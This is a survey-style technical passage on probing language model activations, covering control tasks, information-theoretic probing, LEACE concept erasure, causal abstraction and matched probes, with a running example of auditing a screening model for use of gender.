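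Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the check on high probe accuracy, and researchers now adapt the random labels to test for specific shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all the activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

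Selectivity is much less helpful when a probe fails. A probe that scores 50% on both tasks has the same selectivity, zero, as one that scores 95% on both. Choosing probes for their selectivity may also favor ones that miss information the model encodes. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find each word's parent in the dependency tree, with settings tuned for selectivity. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single matrix, much as an attention head does with two, reached 91.0%. An MLP with two hidden layers reached 92.8% but was less selective. They concluded that some of the information about syntax in ELMo is not available to a bilinear function.

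Control tasks can still help when a misleading baseline makes a layer seem to have learned nothing about a property. An MLP labeled parts of speech no better from ELMo's second layer (97.0%) than from untrained recurrent layers placed on top of ELMo's word vectors (97.1%). On the control task, however, it reached only about 88% from the second layer, compared with about 95% from the untrained layers. Word identity was harder to read from the second layer, so Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe must have relied on something the model had learned when it labeled parts of speech from that layer.

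These figures are also evidence against the assumption behind control tasks, that only the probe itself can learn random labels. Probes of the same design learned random labels better from one set of activations than from another, so the control score also depends on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a prompt-based probing method. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real part-of-speech labels. By that measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

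### Simple probes derived from the readout

Selectivity can rank probe families, but it doesn't explain why one should stop at linear probes or at MLPs of a certain size. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* bases this choice on the requirement that a probe family treat two models alike if they behave identically, rather than on copying the model. It derives its hierarchy of polynomial probes from this requirement in a few steps.

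Let r and r* be the final activations of the two models on the same input, and L and L* their readout matrices, which turn these activations into a score for each output. If the models give every output the same score, then

L* r* = L r on every input

If L* has full rank, different activations get different scores, so the activations can be recovered from the scores. This gives r* = M r, with the same matrix M for every input. M is invertible if L also has full rank and the first model's activations span the whole space. If the readout adds a constant to each score, r* can also differ from M r by a fixed shift.

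Any probe that reads a concept from r should therefore have a counterpart in the same family that reads it from r*. Linear probes pass this test, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Polynomials up to any fixed degree also pass. A probe restricted to a few chosen products of activations fails, because a change of coordinates spreads each product over many others. In an experiment with 64 activations, a quadratic probe limited to 50 products chosen in the original coordinates fell to an R² of −18.3 when the coordinates changed, far worse than always predicting the average, which gives an R² of 0. A full quadratic probe carried over almost exactly. So a null result from the restricted probe might reflect only the coordinates in which a model happens to store its activations.

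MLPs with a fixed number of hidden units would pass the same test, since a change of coordinates only alters the weights of their first layer. The paper's definition excludes them because it requires a shallow family to consist of all weighted sums of a finite list of functions. The sum of two MLPs with 10 hidden units each may need 20, so they don't form such a family. The polynomial hierarchy depends as much on this definition as on the symmetry, and someone who defines shallow probes differently could keep MLPs.

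The experiments also show that a probe's failure at one degree does not rule out success at a higher one. On a series of parity tasks that needed polynomials of degree N, those of degree N − 1 stayed at chance for every N from 2 to 8. Researchers cannot keep raising the degree, however, because the number of coefficients grows too quickly. With 768 activations, a full polynomial has 296,065 coefficients at degree 2 and about 76 million at degree 3. Even with 60 inputs, a full quadratic probe overfitted on the agreement task. It scored 0.872 in AUROC on the largest Pythia model tested, while a probe that multiplies two readings scored 0.955. A full quadratic probe can compute anything the simpler probe can, so its lower score reflects how it was trained, not a limit on what it could compute.

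The symmetry is exact only at the final readout, and the paper leaves open which symmetries hold at earlier layers. The later layers of a transformer also contain softmaxes and other non-polynomial functions, so a null result from this hierarchy can't rule out that those layers compute the concept, even though the result doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

### The case for the best probe available

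Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued against restraining probes at all. In their view the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between the activations and a concept. For any probe q,

I(R; Y) = H(Y) − loss of q + D

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the probe's probabilities from the true ones. D is never negative, so H(Y) minus the loss is a lower bound on the mutual information, whichever probe one uses. A more accurate probe has a smaller D and gives a tighter bound, so researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex. The distinction between finding structure and learning the task disappears, because a probe can learn the task only if the activations contain what the task requires.

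They rejected selectivity for similar reasons. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that stores each word's label, so preferring selective probes means preferring probes that are bad at memorising, and memorising words is part of knowing a language. They took Hewitt and Liang's mislabeled plurals as a reason to use a better probe rather than a simpler one.

A lower bound is useful when a probe succeeds, but a failed probe gives a lower bound of zero, which is true of any activations. The linear probe in the two-sign example gives this bound even though the activations determine the answer. Concluding that the information is absent would require knowing that D is zero, which can't be determined from the loss alone.

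Pimentel and colleagues also showed why a true null result, with no mutual information at all, should almost never occur. They assumed that no two sentences give a model the same activations. The activations R are a function of the sentence S, and under this assumption S is also a function of R. The data processing inequality then applies in both directions:

I(R; Y) ≤ I(S; Y) and I(S; Y) ≤ I(R; Y)

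The two quantities must be equal. They defended the assumption for BERT by pointing out that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible lists of activations, so two sentences have essentially no chance of sharing the same list. This argument ignores the rounding of numbers in real computers. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved the assumption for decoder-only transformers.

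If the activations are as informative as the sentence, they contain information about every concept the sentence gives a clue to. A perfect probe would therefore tell us only about language, not about the model, as the 2020 paper acknowledges.

Their own probes fell well short of perfect. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLPs of varying depth and size and kept the best. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's activations determine the word, so a perfect probe would do at least as well with BERT as with fastText. But in six of the eleven languages, the best MLP predicted parts of speech no better from BERT than from fastText. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Sampling error aside, the best MLP must have missed at least 0.13 bits of information that BERT's activations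 contained.

The 2020 paper called for a better definition of how easily a learner can extract information. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) offered one that limits how much data the learner has seen. An idealised learner starts with no idea of how the activations relate to the concept and updates its beliefs on N labeled examples. The framework then measures how much the activations lower the learner's expected loss. This value can be negative, because activations can mislead a learner that has little data. With very few examples, the learner predicted worse using BERT's long activation vectors than a simple distribution that ignored them.

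As N grows, the measure approaches the V-information of the learner's family, so the choice of family matters again. For smaller N, a null result shows that a learner trained from scratch on N examples couldn't decode the concept. But the model's later layers learned to decode these activations during training, usually from far more data than any probe gets.

### When a probe could certify absence

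*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) derives a strict condition for concluding that a distinction is absent, without using probabilities. The theory describes an observer by the pairs of inputs it can tell apart. If a probe gives different outputs for two inputs, the model's activations on them must differ too. Identical outputs can mean either that the activations are the same or that the probe has mapped different activations to the same output. A probe can therefore establish that a model draws no distinction between inputs only where the probe loses no information about the activations it reads.

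This follows almost directly from the definitions, but they treat two lists of activations as either told apart or not, with nothing in between. In exact arithmetic, a weighted sum with random weights almost never gives two different lists of activations the same total, for the same reason that two sentences almost never share their activations. Nearly every linear probe would then lose no information, yet nobody would accept its failure to predict a concept as proof that the concept is absent. If the probe's output is rounded or reduced to yes or no, enormous numbers of activations produce the same output, and the probe cannot meet the condition. Mahran acknowledges that networks often store features in overlapping directions and separate them only up to some interference, which makes separation a matter of degree.

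The result also concerns pairs of inputs, not labeled concepts. A probe for an applicant's gender can safely give the same output for two applications that differ only in the applicant's home town, if the town gives no clue to gender. The probe only has to preserve information that bears on gender, not every difference between inputs. To show that the whole model doesn't distinguish two inputs, the probe would need access to all the activations that later layers can read, because the inputs may have the same activations at one token and different ones at another, where attention can pick up the difference.

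If different prompts always produce different activations in a language model, a probe that met the condition of losing no information would separate every pair of prompts, so it could never show that a concept is absent. But Mahran's result concerns only whether the activations differ. A matched probe is meant to support the claim that the later layers couldn't use such a difference to predict the concept, and Mahran's result doesn't rule that out.

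### What each view can say about absence

Either approach could be useful to an employer who wants to show that a screening model ignores gender. If a well-trained linear probe on one layer fails, the employer can say that no weighted sum of that layer's activations gives a better probability of gender than a guess. This claim is narrow but fairly easy to support, because linear probes are easy to train. It would matter to someone planning to monitor the model with a linear probe, but it would not reassure a rejected applicant, because the later layers can combine activations in ways that a weighted sum cannot.

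On the unrestricted view, the best evidence that a model's activations contain no information about gender would come from the applications themselves. If nothing in the applications correlates with gender, nothing the model computes from them can carry information about it. This will rarely be true of real applications, which contain names, schools and career breaks. If the applications contain any clue, the activations almost certainly preserve it, and the failure of even a very large probe would mean only that nobody had managed to extract it.

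## The case for intervention instead of decoding

A probe is not part of the model, and its score depends partly on how it was trained. Many researchers would rather test directly whether the model uses a piece of information, by changing the activations while the model runs and watching its output. If altering what the activations hold about gender changes whom a screening model shortlists, the model uses that information, whether or not a probe can read it. The choice of probe family can still matter, because changing one concept and leaving everything else alone requires knowing how the activations encode it, and the usual way to find out is to train a probe or something very similar.

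### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021. *LEACE* (2023) repeats their experiment on BERT, with part of speech as the concept. The experimenter removes the concept from one layer's activations, runs the remaining layers, and measures how much worse BERT becomes at predicting words. Almost any damage to a network makes it perform worse, so a control run deletes random directions. If removing the concept does much more harm than the control, BERT was using the concept.

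Elazar and colleagues removed concepts by iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it used, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this many times. In the replication, 20 rounds removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and a new probe could still predict part of speech better than always guessing the most common tag. With nearly half of the dimensions gone, it is hard to attribute any resulting change in the model's behavior to the loss of part of speech.

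### What LEACE removes

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces these rounds with a single formula. It relies on a theorem that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess, under cross-entropy or any other convex loss, if and only if every class has the same mean activations.

For a convex loss, a linear probe's average loss over the examples of a class is never lower than its loss at the class's mean. So if all the classes share one mean, the probe can do no better than a constant guess, which is all it could make if it saw that mean every time. For the other half of the proof, if two class means differ, a probe can get a lower cross-entropy loss than any constant guess by giving a little weight to the direction of the difference.

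To erase a concept, one therefore has to make the class means equal, and LEACE does this with

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here x is a list of activations and μ is its average over all inputs. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from x. It moves the activations less on average than any other linear edit that equalises the means. For part of speech, it removes 17 dimensions, compared with 360 for INLP. There is no training gap because the formula needs only averages and correlations, although these still have to be estimated from data.

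With this gentler edit, erasing part of speech barely affected BERT's predictions before layer 8 and harmed them most at layer 11. Erasing it with INLP had the largest effect at layer 6, and linear probes decoded part of speech best from earlier layers.

Later layers might rebuild a concept that was erased from an earlier layer, so *LEACE* also erases part of speech from every layer in turn. It fits each eraser to activations that the earlier erasures have changed. The table gives the resulting loss in bits per byte of text for four language models. The last column is the loss from predicting each token by its overall frequency alone.

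| Model | Unedited | Random directions erased | Part of speech erased | Frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

These models clearly depend on something the erasure removed. But Pythia 12B performed worse than a table of token frequencies, which doesn't use the part of speech of earlier words. Losing part of speech therefore can't be the whole explanation, and some of the harm probably comes from giving the layers activations unlike any they received in training. An older erasure method raised LLaMA 7B's loss to 3.24, and *LEACE* notes that using this method alone would have led researchers to overestimate the effect of part of speech.

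### What an unchanged output would show

Suppose an experimenter erases a concept and the output stays the same. *LEACE* says this shows that the model can't use the concept only if V, the family of probes that the erasure defeats, is "expressive enough relative to" the model. For LEACE's own erasure method, V includes only linear probes. The argument from a matched probe also requires V to contain what the later layers compute.

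In the two-sign example, the mean of (x₁, x₂) is (0, 0) whether the signs agree or differ. Because the class means are already equal, LEACE leaves every activation unchanged. The next layer still computes whether the signs differ, and the output doesn't change. An experimenter would be wrong to conclude from this that the model ignores the concept.

Any erasure method built on a probe family can remove only what probes in that family can find, so it has nothing to remove after a null result. Amnesic probing can therefore test whether the model uses a concept that a probe found, but not whether it uses one that the whole family missed.

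LEACE's guarantee is narrow even where it changes the activations. In one test, a linear classifier predicted people's professions from BERT's activations for their biographies. Its rate of recognising a profession correctly typically differed by 0.198 between women and men. Erasing gender with LEACE lowered this gap to 0.084, but refitting the classifier to the erased activations raised it to 0.158. LEACE equalises the mean activations of women and men overall, but the means for female and male nurses, for example, can still differ.

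Erasing a concept so that a broader family of probes can't detect it is much harder. Earlier researchers tried to do this for kernel classifiers, which draw curved boundaries, and found that an eraser fitted to one kernel did not protect well against others. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking all nonlinear probes without destroying other information requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. So no one has an equivalent of LEACE for the functions that several transformer layers can compute.

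### When probe scores and behaviour disagree

Another argument for intervention is that a probe's score can be a poor guide to a model's behaviour. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 open language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They compared the probes' scores with the models' results on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and a model gets the pair right if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability.

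Across the models, the structural probe's score explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, which was not statistically significant. A probe that picks out each word's parent explained none. Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only anaphor agreement, such as matching "herself" to the right noun, was significantly related to any syntax probe's score. That may be a coincidence, because a control probe trained on similarities in word meaning also predicted accuracy on one grammatical task. Agarwal and colleagues then looked at single links that a sentence pair seems to depend on, such as the link from a subject to its verb. Whether the probe found the link matched whether the model got the pair right only 40–60% of the time.

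For null results, this means that models with low probe scores were not reliably worse at grammar. But the study compares scores across models and doesn't intervene on any of them. All three probes are also linear maps followed by a distance between words, so they are less expressive than an attention head. A probe about as limited as these missed syntax that Pimentel and colleagues' attentional probe recovered. A model may also get many pairs right from local cues, without the whole tree. The results are good evidence against relying on these probes, but leave open whether matched probes' scores would track behaviour more closely.

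Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, found a clearer separation inside a single model. They gave Qwen2.5-3B prompts that set one key to a word such as "apple" and, hundreds of filler tokens later, set a second key to "banana". After more filler, the prompt asked for the first key's value. The model was right on 20% of trials with 256 filler tokens and never right with 512. Most of its errors were other words from the list of about 50 possible answers.

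On those trials, a linear probe on the final layer's activations recovered the right word 74% of the time with 256 filler tokens and 39% with 512, compared with about 2% for guessing. Karim and colleagues also copied activations from successful runs into failed ones. Activations from late attention layers tended to restore the right answer, and those from late MLP layers tended to spoil it. Repeating the correct pairing every 128 tokens raised the model's score from 0 to 399 out of 400, even with 1,024 filler tokens.

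The probe here nearly matched what the rest of the model could compute, because its labels were the model's own possible answers and little remains after the final layer except a normalisation and the linear output layer. The model could have used the right word but didn't. This result counts against inferring from a probe's success that the model uses the information. It doesn't count against inferring from a probe's failure that the model doesn't use it, because that inference needs only an upper bound on use.

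### Interventions need a function family too

Interventions can be nonlinear. A researcher could translate the activations into coordinates that separate the concept from everything else, change the concept there, and translate back. In the two-sign example, (x₁, x₂) can become (x₁x₂, x₂), where the first coordinate encodes whether the signs agree. Flipping its sign and translating back flips x₁ and leaves x₂ alone, and the network's answer changes, as it should. LEACE would not change the same activations at all.

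Such a translation is called an alignment map, φ. It must be invertible, so that every edited list of coordinates corresponds to a list of activations. Researchers use alignment maps to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm, an approach called causal abstraction. In the indirect object identification task, for example, a model completes sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to". An algorithm for this task might work out whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, then pick the name that should come next.

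The experimenter chooses some coordinates of φ to stand for the name order and runs the network on two sentences, which produce activations r and r* at the same layer. The edited activations are

r′ = φ⁻¹(φ(r), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(r*))

The network continues from r′, and the experimenter compares its output with the algorithm's output after the same swap. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the two outputs agree. To find a good φ, the experimenter trains it to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's, much as one trains a probe to match labels.

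Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. Their theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as sentences are;
- different inputs give different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some activations would produce each possible output;
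- the network has room to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can identify the input from the activations because no two inputs share them. It can then make each swap yield activations that produce the answer the algorithm predicts. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that the network works like the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the map in their proof is an extreme form of overfitting, and that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

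Their experiments show that training can find very flexible maps anyway. They compared orthogonal linear maps with RevNets, which are invertible networks of adjustable size. On a puzzle about whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal, the largest RevNet reached over 80% with a small, randomly initialised network. On the indirect object task, RevNets reached 100% with randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. These randomly initialised networks can't do the tasks, so the experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes they can.

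The largest Pythia model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer RevNet aligned it almost perfectly at every stage of training. A linear map did so only once the model had finished training. The RevNet's accuracy was low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, so much of its success came from learning particular names.

Tiago Pimentel, who helped devise the architectural bottleneck principle, is one of Sutter's co-authors, and their paper compares the problem directly with the older dispute about probes. Researchers who insist on linear maps may miss concepts that a model encodes in other ways, but without that limit they have no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. A failed alignment is also ambiguous. An algorithm that copies the first input scored around 50% with every map, but Sutter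 and colleagues found signs that the network's activations did hold that input, and they attribute the failure to the RevNet being too small.

### Would a matched map escape the dilemma?

An obvious way to apply matching here is to allow only maps that the later layers could compute. Sutter and colleagues didn't test such maps, so we can only reason about what would happen.

How tightly this limit constrains the map would depend on the layer. The experimenters intervened in the middle of the Pythia models, and in the largest one 12 of the 24 layers remained above that point. A four-layer RevNet with 64 hidden units was enough to align the untrained model almost perfectly. Twelve transformer layers, each with far more hidden units, could probably compute something similar if someone chose their weights for the purpose, so a map matched to those layers would probably still align an untrained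 network with an algorithm it doesn't implement. The limit would be much tighter near the output, where little more than a linear map remains.

A matched family also limits only the reading half of the procedure. The later layers read activations, so their architecture is a reason to limit φ. But the experimenter also writes activations using φ⁻¹, which no later layer does. One could add a separate rule for writing, for instance that the edited activations must resemble those the earlier layers produce on real inputs.

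The same gap weakens any claim that a concept is absent because no alignment was found. Unlike a matched probe, a search over matched maps could fail even though the later layers read the concept, because no map in the family both reads it and has a suitable inverse. Restricting the map to what the later layers can compute might reduce false successes in the last layers, but a failed intervention still wouldn't show that the later layers can't read the concept, as a failed matched probe is supposed to.

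### Why deleting one direction is not enough

Many researchers use a simpler intervention than any of these. They take the direction w (of length 1) that a linear probe found, delete it from the activations,

r′ = r − (r · w) w

and look at the model's accuracy. They read a large drop as a sign that the model needs the concept and no drop as a sign that it doesn't. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, checked whether the concept had really gone, by training a new probe on the edited activations. The models included small transformers, recurrent networks and Mamba, an architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention. They learned to track the parity of a string of bits, the result of a series of permutations, or how many brackets were open.

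The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case. For Mamba on parity, it scored 98.8% after the deletion, compared with 98.7% before. Jiang explains this with activations that hold two copies of a label, (y, y). If the probe happens to read the first copy, deleting its direction leaves (0, y). The label is still there, but a model now fails if it reads the first copy and is unaffected if it reads the second.

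By the theorem behind LEACE, a deletion defeats linear probes only if it removes the whole difference between the class means. A probe's weights need not point along that difference, so deleting the direction they define can fail. With two copies of a label, the class means differ along the diagonal (1, 1), and deleting that direction removes both copies. For a yes/no concept such as parity, deleting the one direction along which the class means differ is enough to defeat linear probes.

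Jiang used INLP instead, deleting up to 100 of 128 dimensions, and compared the effect with that of deleting the same number of random directions. On parity and permutations, deleting one direction had removed at most 4.9% of the models' accuracy above chance. Deleting the INLP directions removed between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while random deletions removed at most 3.9%. The models did use these concepts, even though deleting one direction had little effect.

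One of the four training runs of Mamba on parity gave the opposite result. After 23 deletions, a new linear probe scored 51.4%, barely above chance, yet the model lost no accuracy. The new probe may have missed something that another linear probe could find, so the result does not necessarily mean that the model was using something no linear probe could read. This happened after the last layer, where a linear probe for the model's own answers is again close to a matched one and should have done about as well as the model.

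Jiang also trained MLP probes with 256 hidden units to check whether the linear probes missed anything. At the layers that mattered most to the study, the MLPs scored at most 0.75 points higher than the linear probes, although at Mamba's first layer they scored about 6 points higher on bracket depth. This is weak evidence that the models had no nonlinear copy of the concept, because an MLP can barely improve on a linear probe that already scores above 99%, even if a second copy exists. Training the MLP after the linear erasure would be a better test. Jiang leaves the removal of nonlinear copies as an open problem.

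A comparison between models trained for different purposes is closer to an absence claim. Some learned to predict the type of the innermost open bracket, and others only whether the nesting was deep or shallow. Jiang probed both groups for bracket type, at positions chosen so that counting brackets or looking at the last few tokens wouldn't help. At the transformer's third of four layers, the probes scored:

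| Model trained to predict | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket type | 96.1% | 96.9% |
| Depth | 56.0% | 52.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. The high scores in the first row show that both probes can read bracket type when training favors making it readable. This makes their near-failure in the second row more informative. But the MLP's lower score in that row is a sign of overfitting, and neither probe copies the next transformer layer. In pretrained models, the difference between the two groups also disappeared when Jiang compared them at equal task accuracy.

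### What an intervention adds to a matched null result

Some interventions need neither a probe nor a map. Jiang took pairs of inputs with different answers and copied all the activations at one token from one run into the other. On the parity task, doing this at the second-to-last layer of a 130-million-parameter Mamba model restored 97.5% of the difference in the correct answer's score. Deleting the probe's direction at the last layer had reduced the same model's performance by only 0.02%.

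Suppose a matched probe for gender fails on a screening model. An experimenter could write pairs of applications that differ only in their clues to gender, copy the activations at the probed layer and token from one to the other, and compare the model's ratings. If the ratings consistently move in favour of one gender, the probe's failure can't support a claim that gender information is absent. The probe may have been badly trained, or its family may have been too narrow. If the ratings don't move, the experimenter has evidence for absence that doesn't depend on how well a probe was trained, which is hard to verify when the matched family is large.

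An unchanged rating is still evidence only about the place where the experimenter made the swap. The same clue may also be present at other tokens, as it is in the example with two copies. An experimenter who doesn't know where the clue is would have to swap the activations at every token. This has the same effect as giving the model the other application, so it is a behavioural test that needs no access to the activations.

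For some concepts, nobody can write pairs of inputs that differ only in that concept. An experimenter can easily change the name on an application, but changing whether a report is true without changing its text leaves the model's input the same. The experimenter would have to edit the activations instead, which again requires knowing how the model encodes truth. Even a complete set of swaps tests only the model's present weights on the inputs tried. It can't show that the later layers would be unable to use the concept after further training, though a null result from a matched probe might.

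## Which part of the model to match

A probe meant to be as expressive as the model's later layers can copy different parts of them. Pimentel and colleagues copied part of one attention head. Other options are a whole block (an attention layer followed by an MLP), only the final readout, or everything between the probed layer and the output. Each choice gives a different family V, so a null result supports a different claim. A null result from a copy of one head's attention weights supports the claim that no head of that size could use the concept to decide which words to attend to. If the probe copies everything after the probed layer, the claim is that nothing the rest of the model could compute predicts the concept.

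### Passing on what a layer cannot read

Even if the next layer can't read a concept, a later layer may be able to, although it sees only what the next layer passes on. The data processing inequality rules this out for mutual information but not for V-information. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, worked out when it can happen. They call activations "guarded" against a concept if the activations contain less than some small amount ε of V-information about it for a chosen probe family. In log-linear guardedness, that family is linear probes. They then ask whether another linear classifier, trained on the guarded activations for a different task, can reveal the concept through its predictions.

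The two-sign example, where a linear probe gains 0 bits, shows how it can. Let the model's next layer be linear with four outputs, whose weights on (x₁, x₂) are 5 times (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Its scores are:

| x₁ | x₂ | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Signs differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 | no |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 | yes |
| −1 | −1 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | no |
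| +1 | −1 | 0 | −10 | 0 | 10 | yes |

For each row, a softmax assigns a probability of more than 99.99% to the class for the correct quadrant. The next layer can then compute whether the signs differ just by adding the probabilities of classes 2 and 4. A linear probe gains almost the full bit from the softmax's output, but nothing from the four scores before the softmax, which are still weighted sums of x₁ and x₂.

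A probe that copies the four-class layer but has only two outputs, one for each answer, is ordinary logistic regression and can't answer the question. The four-class layer can't answer it either, but it transforms the activations so that the next layer can. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this can happen for any yes/no concept where flat boundaries divide the activations into K regions, each containing only one of the two labels. Some K-class linear layer then produces predictions from which a linear probe can recover arbitrarily close to 1 bit of information about the concept, even if the original activations were guarded.

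With only two classes, they prove the opposite, that the predictions can't leak a guarded concept. The proof covers simplified linear probes, which can give only two probabilities, δ or 1 − δ. A yes/no linear decision based on another yes/no linear decision is still a yes/no linear decision, so the second classifier adds nothing. The result doesn't extend to ordinary linear probes. In the two-sign example, an ordinary linear probe gains 0 bits from the activations but 0.31 bits from the answers of a unit that says "yes" only at (+1, +1). The proof doesn't apply to this example because a simplified probe could already find something in the activations. Its loss depends only on how many points it gets right, and a linear boundary can get three of the four.

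They have a more practical result about accuracy. Suppose men and women are equally common among the applicants, and no linear classifier can identify gender from the last layer's activations with accuracy more than 2 percentage points above guessing. Then no linear yes/no decision based on those activations can shortlist men and women at rates more than 4 points apart. For a screening model whose final layer makes a single yes/no decision, a linear probe is therefore enough to support an absence claim. The result doesn't extend to a language model that picks one of many thousands of tokens.

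The same authors tested the multiclass case on BERT's activations for short biographies. They first erased gender from the activations until linear probes did at most 2 points better than always guessing the more common gender. They then trained a softmax layer to reveal gender through the class it predicted. With 4 to 8 classes, gender could be recovered perfectly from the predicted class. When they instead trained ordinary classifiers to tell two professions apart, the predictions revealed far less about gender. The softmax result therefore shows only what a later layer could do.

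In a transformer, a concept can pass through a layer even more easily, because a layer that can't use x₁ and x₂ still passes them to the next one. So a null result for one head or block doesn't show what later blocks could do with the same activations.

### How the family shrinks with depth

To cover the rest of the network, a probe of layer ℓ has to copy every layer after ℓ. Let Vₗ be the set of functions that those layers, together with a readout, could compute with any weights.

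At the first layer, this family is nearly the whole architecture. Training the probe amounts to training a new language model on the concept, and if training goes well (see the next section), the probe finds anything the model later computes. If a model takes twenty layers to work out whether two digits have an odd sum, a matched probe on the first layer will find the answer too, though the model has done little more than look up the tokens by then. The probe's success reflects the input and the architecture, and provides almost no information about that layer.

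Each layer further on, the probe loses a layer. Take any function in the family for layer ℓ+1 and put the model's actual layer ℓ+1 in front of it. The result belongs to the family for layer ℓ, because that family allows any weights for layer ℓ+1, including the actual ones. With Rₗ for the activations at layer ℓ, it follows that

I(Rₗ → Y), measured with Vₗ ≥ I(Rₗ₊₁ → Y), measured with Vₗ₊₁

A perfectly trained matched probe's score can only stay level or fall with depth, so a null result at one layer holds for every later layer too. The same doesn't follow for a linear probe, whose score can rise with depth, as Alain and Bengio found in ResNet-50.

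With a matched probe, the interesting layer is the one where the score drops. Suppose a network's activations are two signs, and the probe predicts whether they differ. The network has one hidden layer left, followed by a yes/no linear readout, so the matched probe is an MLP, which gains 1 bit. After the hidden layer, the matched probe is linear. It still gains 1 bit if the hidden layer computes whether the signs differ, but the score falls to 0 if the layer only copies them. In that case the activations still contain all the information, but the linear readout can't use it to compute whether the signs differ.

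A null result near the input would cover nearly the whole model, but the probe family there is so broad that null results will be rare. They are easier to get near the output, but they don't cover what the model did with the concept in earlier layers. For example, a screening model could use an applicant's gender in its middle layers to decide how to weigh a career break, then keep only the resulting score.

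### One token or all of them

More expressivity doesn't help a probe when the token it reads lacks information it needs. If the sign x₁ is in the activations at one word and the sign x₂ is in those at another, neither sign alone shows whether the two differ, so even a probe with unlimited computing power would gain 0 bits about this from either word alone. But one attention head can bring the two signs together, and later layers can compare them.

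A probe that copies an MLP layer can use only one token's activations at a time, because a transformer's MLP layers process each token separately. If the probe fails to find a concept at a token, an MLP layer there couldn't find it either, but attention might by combining information from several tokens. To match all the remaining layers, a probe needs the activations at every token those layers can still read, and attention to combine them. A single token is enough only at the final readout, which uses one token's activations to predict the next token.

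This matters for an auditor who probes a screening model at the last token of each application. A clue to gender may be present only at the applicant's name, hundreds of tokens earlier, until an attention head in a later layer copies it to the last token.

### New weights or the model's own

The probes described so far learn new weights, so they test what the later layers could do. One way to test what the model actually uses is to read activations through its own frozen weights, as Pimentel and colleagues did when they looked for syntax trees in the output of BERT's heads.

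Running all the remaining layers with their own weights gives the model's output. To test for some other concept, the experimenter has to stop partway and train a readout there, which is an ordinary probe on a later layer. A linear probe on layer 20 is also a probe of layer 10 that reads it through ten frozen layers. If linear probes fail at every later layer and token, the model as it stands never puts the concept into a form that a weighted sum can read. This evidence is useful and easy to collect, but the model might still use the concept in some other form, as the four-class layer could, or might start to use it if someone retrained it.

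A quicker method skips the layers in between. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix W to the activations h of an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = Norm(h) W

The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, as if the model had stopped there. Nothing needs training. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that this treats the contributions of all the remaining layers as zero, and that it often gives nonsense. For the models BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. (The same measure gives 0.0068 bits between the smallest and largest of the Pythia models they compared.)

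Their tuned lens first corrects the activations with a matrix A and a shift b, which it learns separately for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

The tuned lens is trained to imitate the model's final output, without any labels for a concept. Belrose and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the training doesn't reward the lens for learning more than the model has learned. Its predictions were less biased than the logit lens's and much closer to the model's own.

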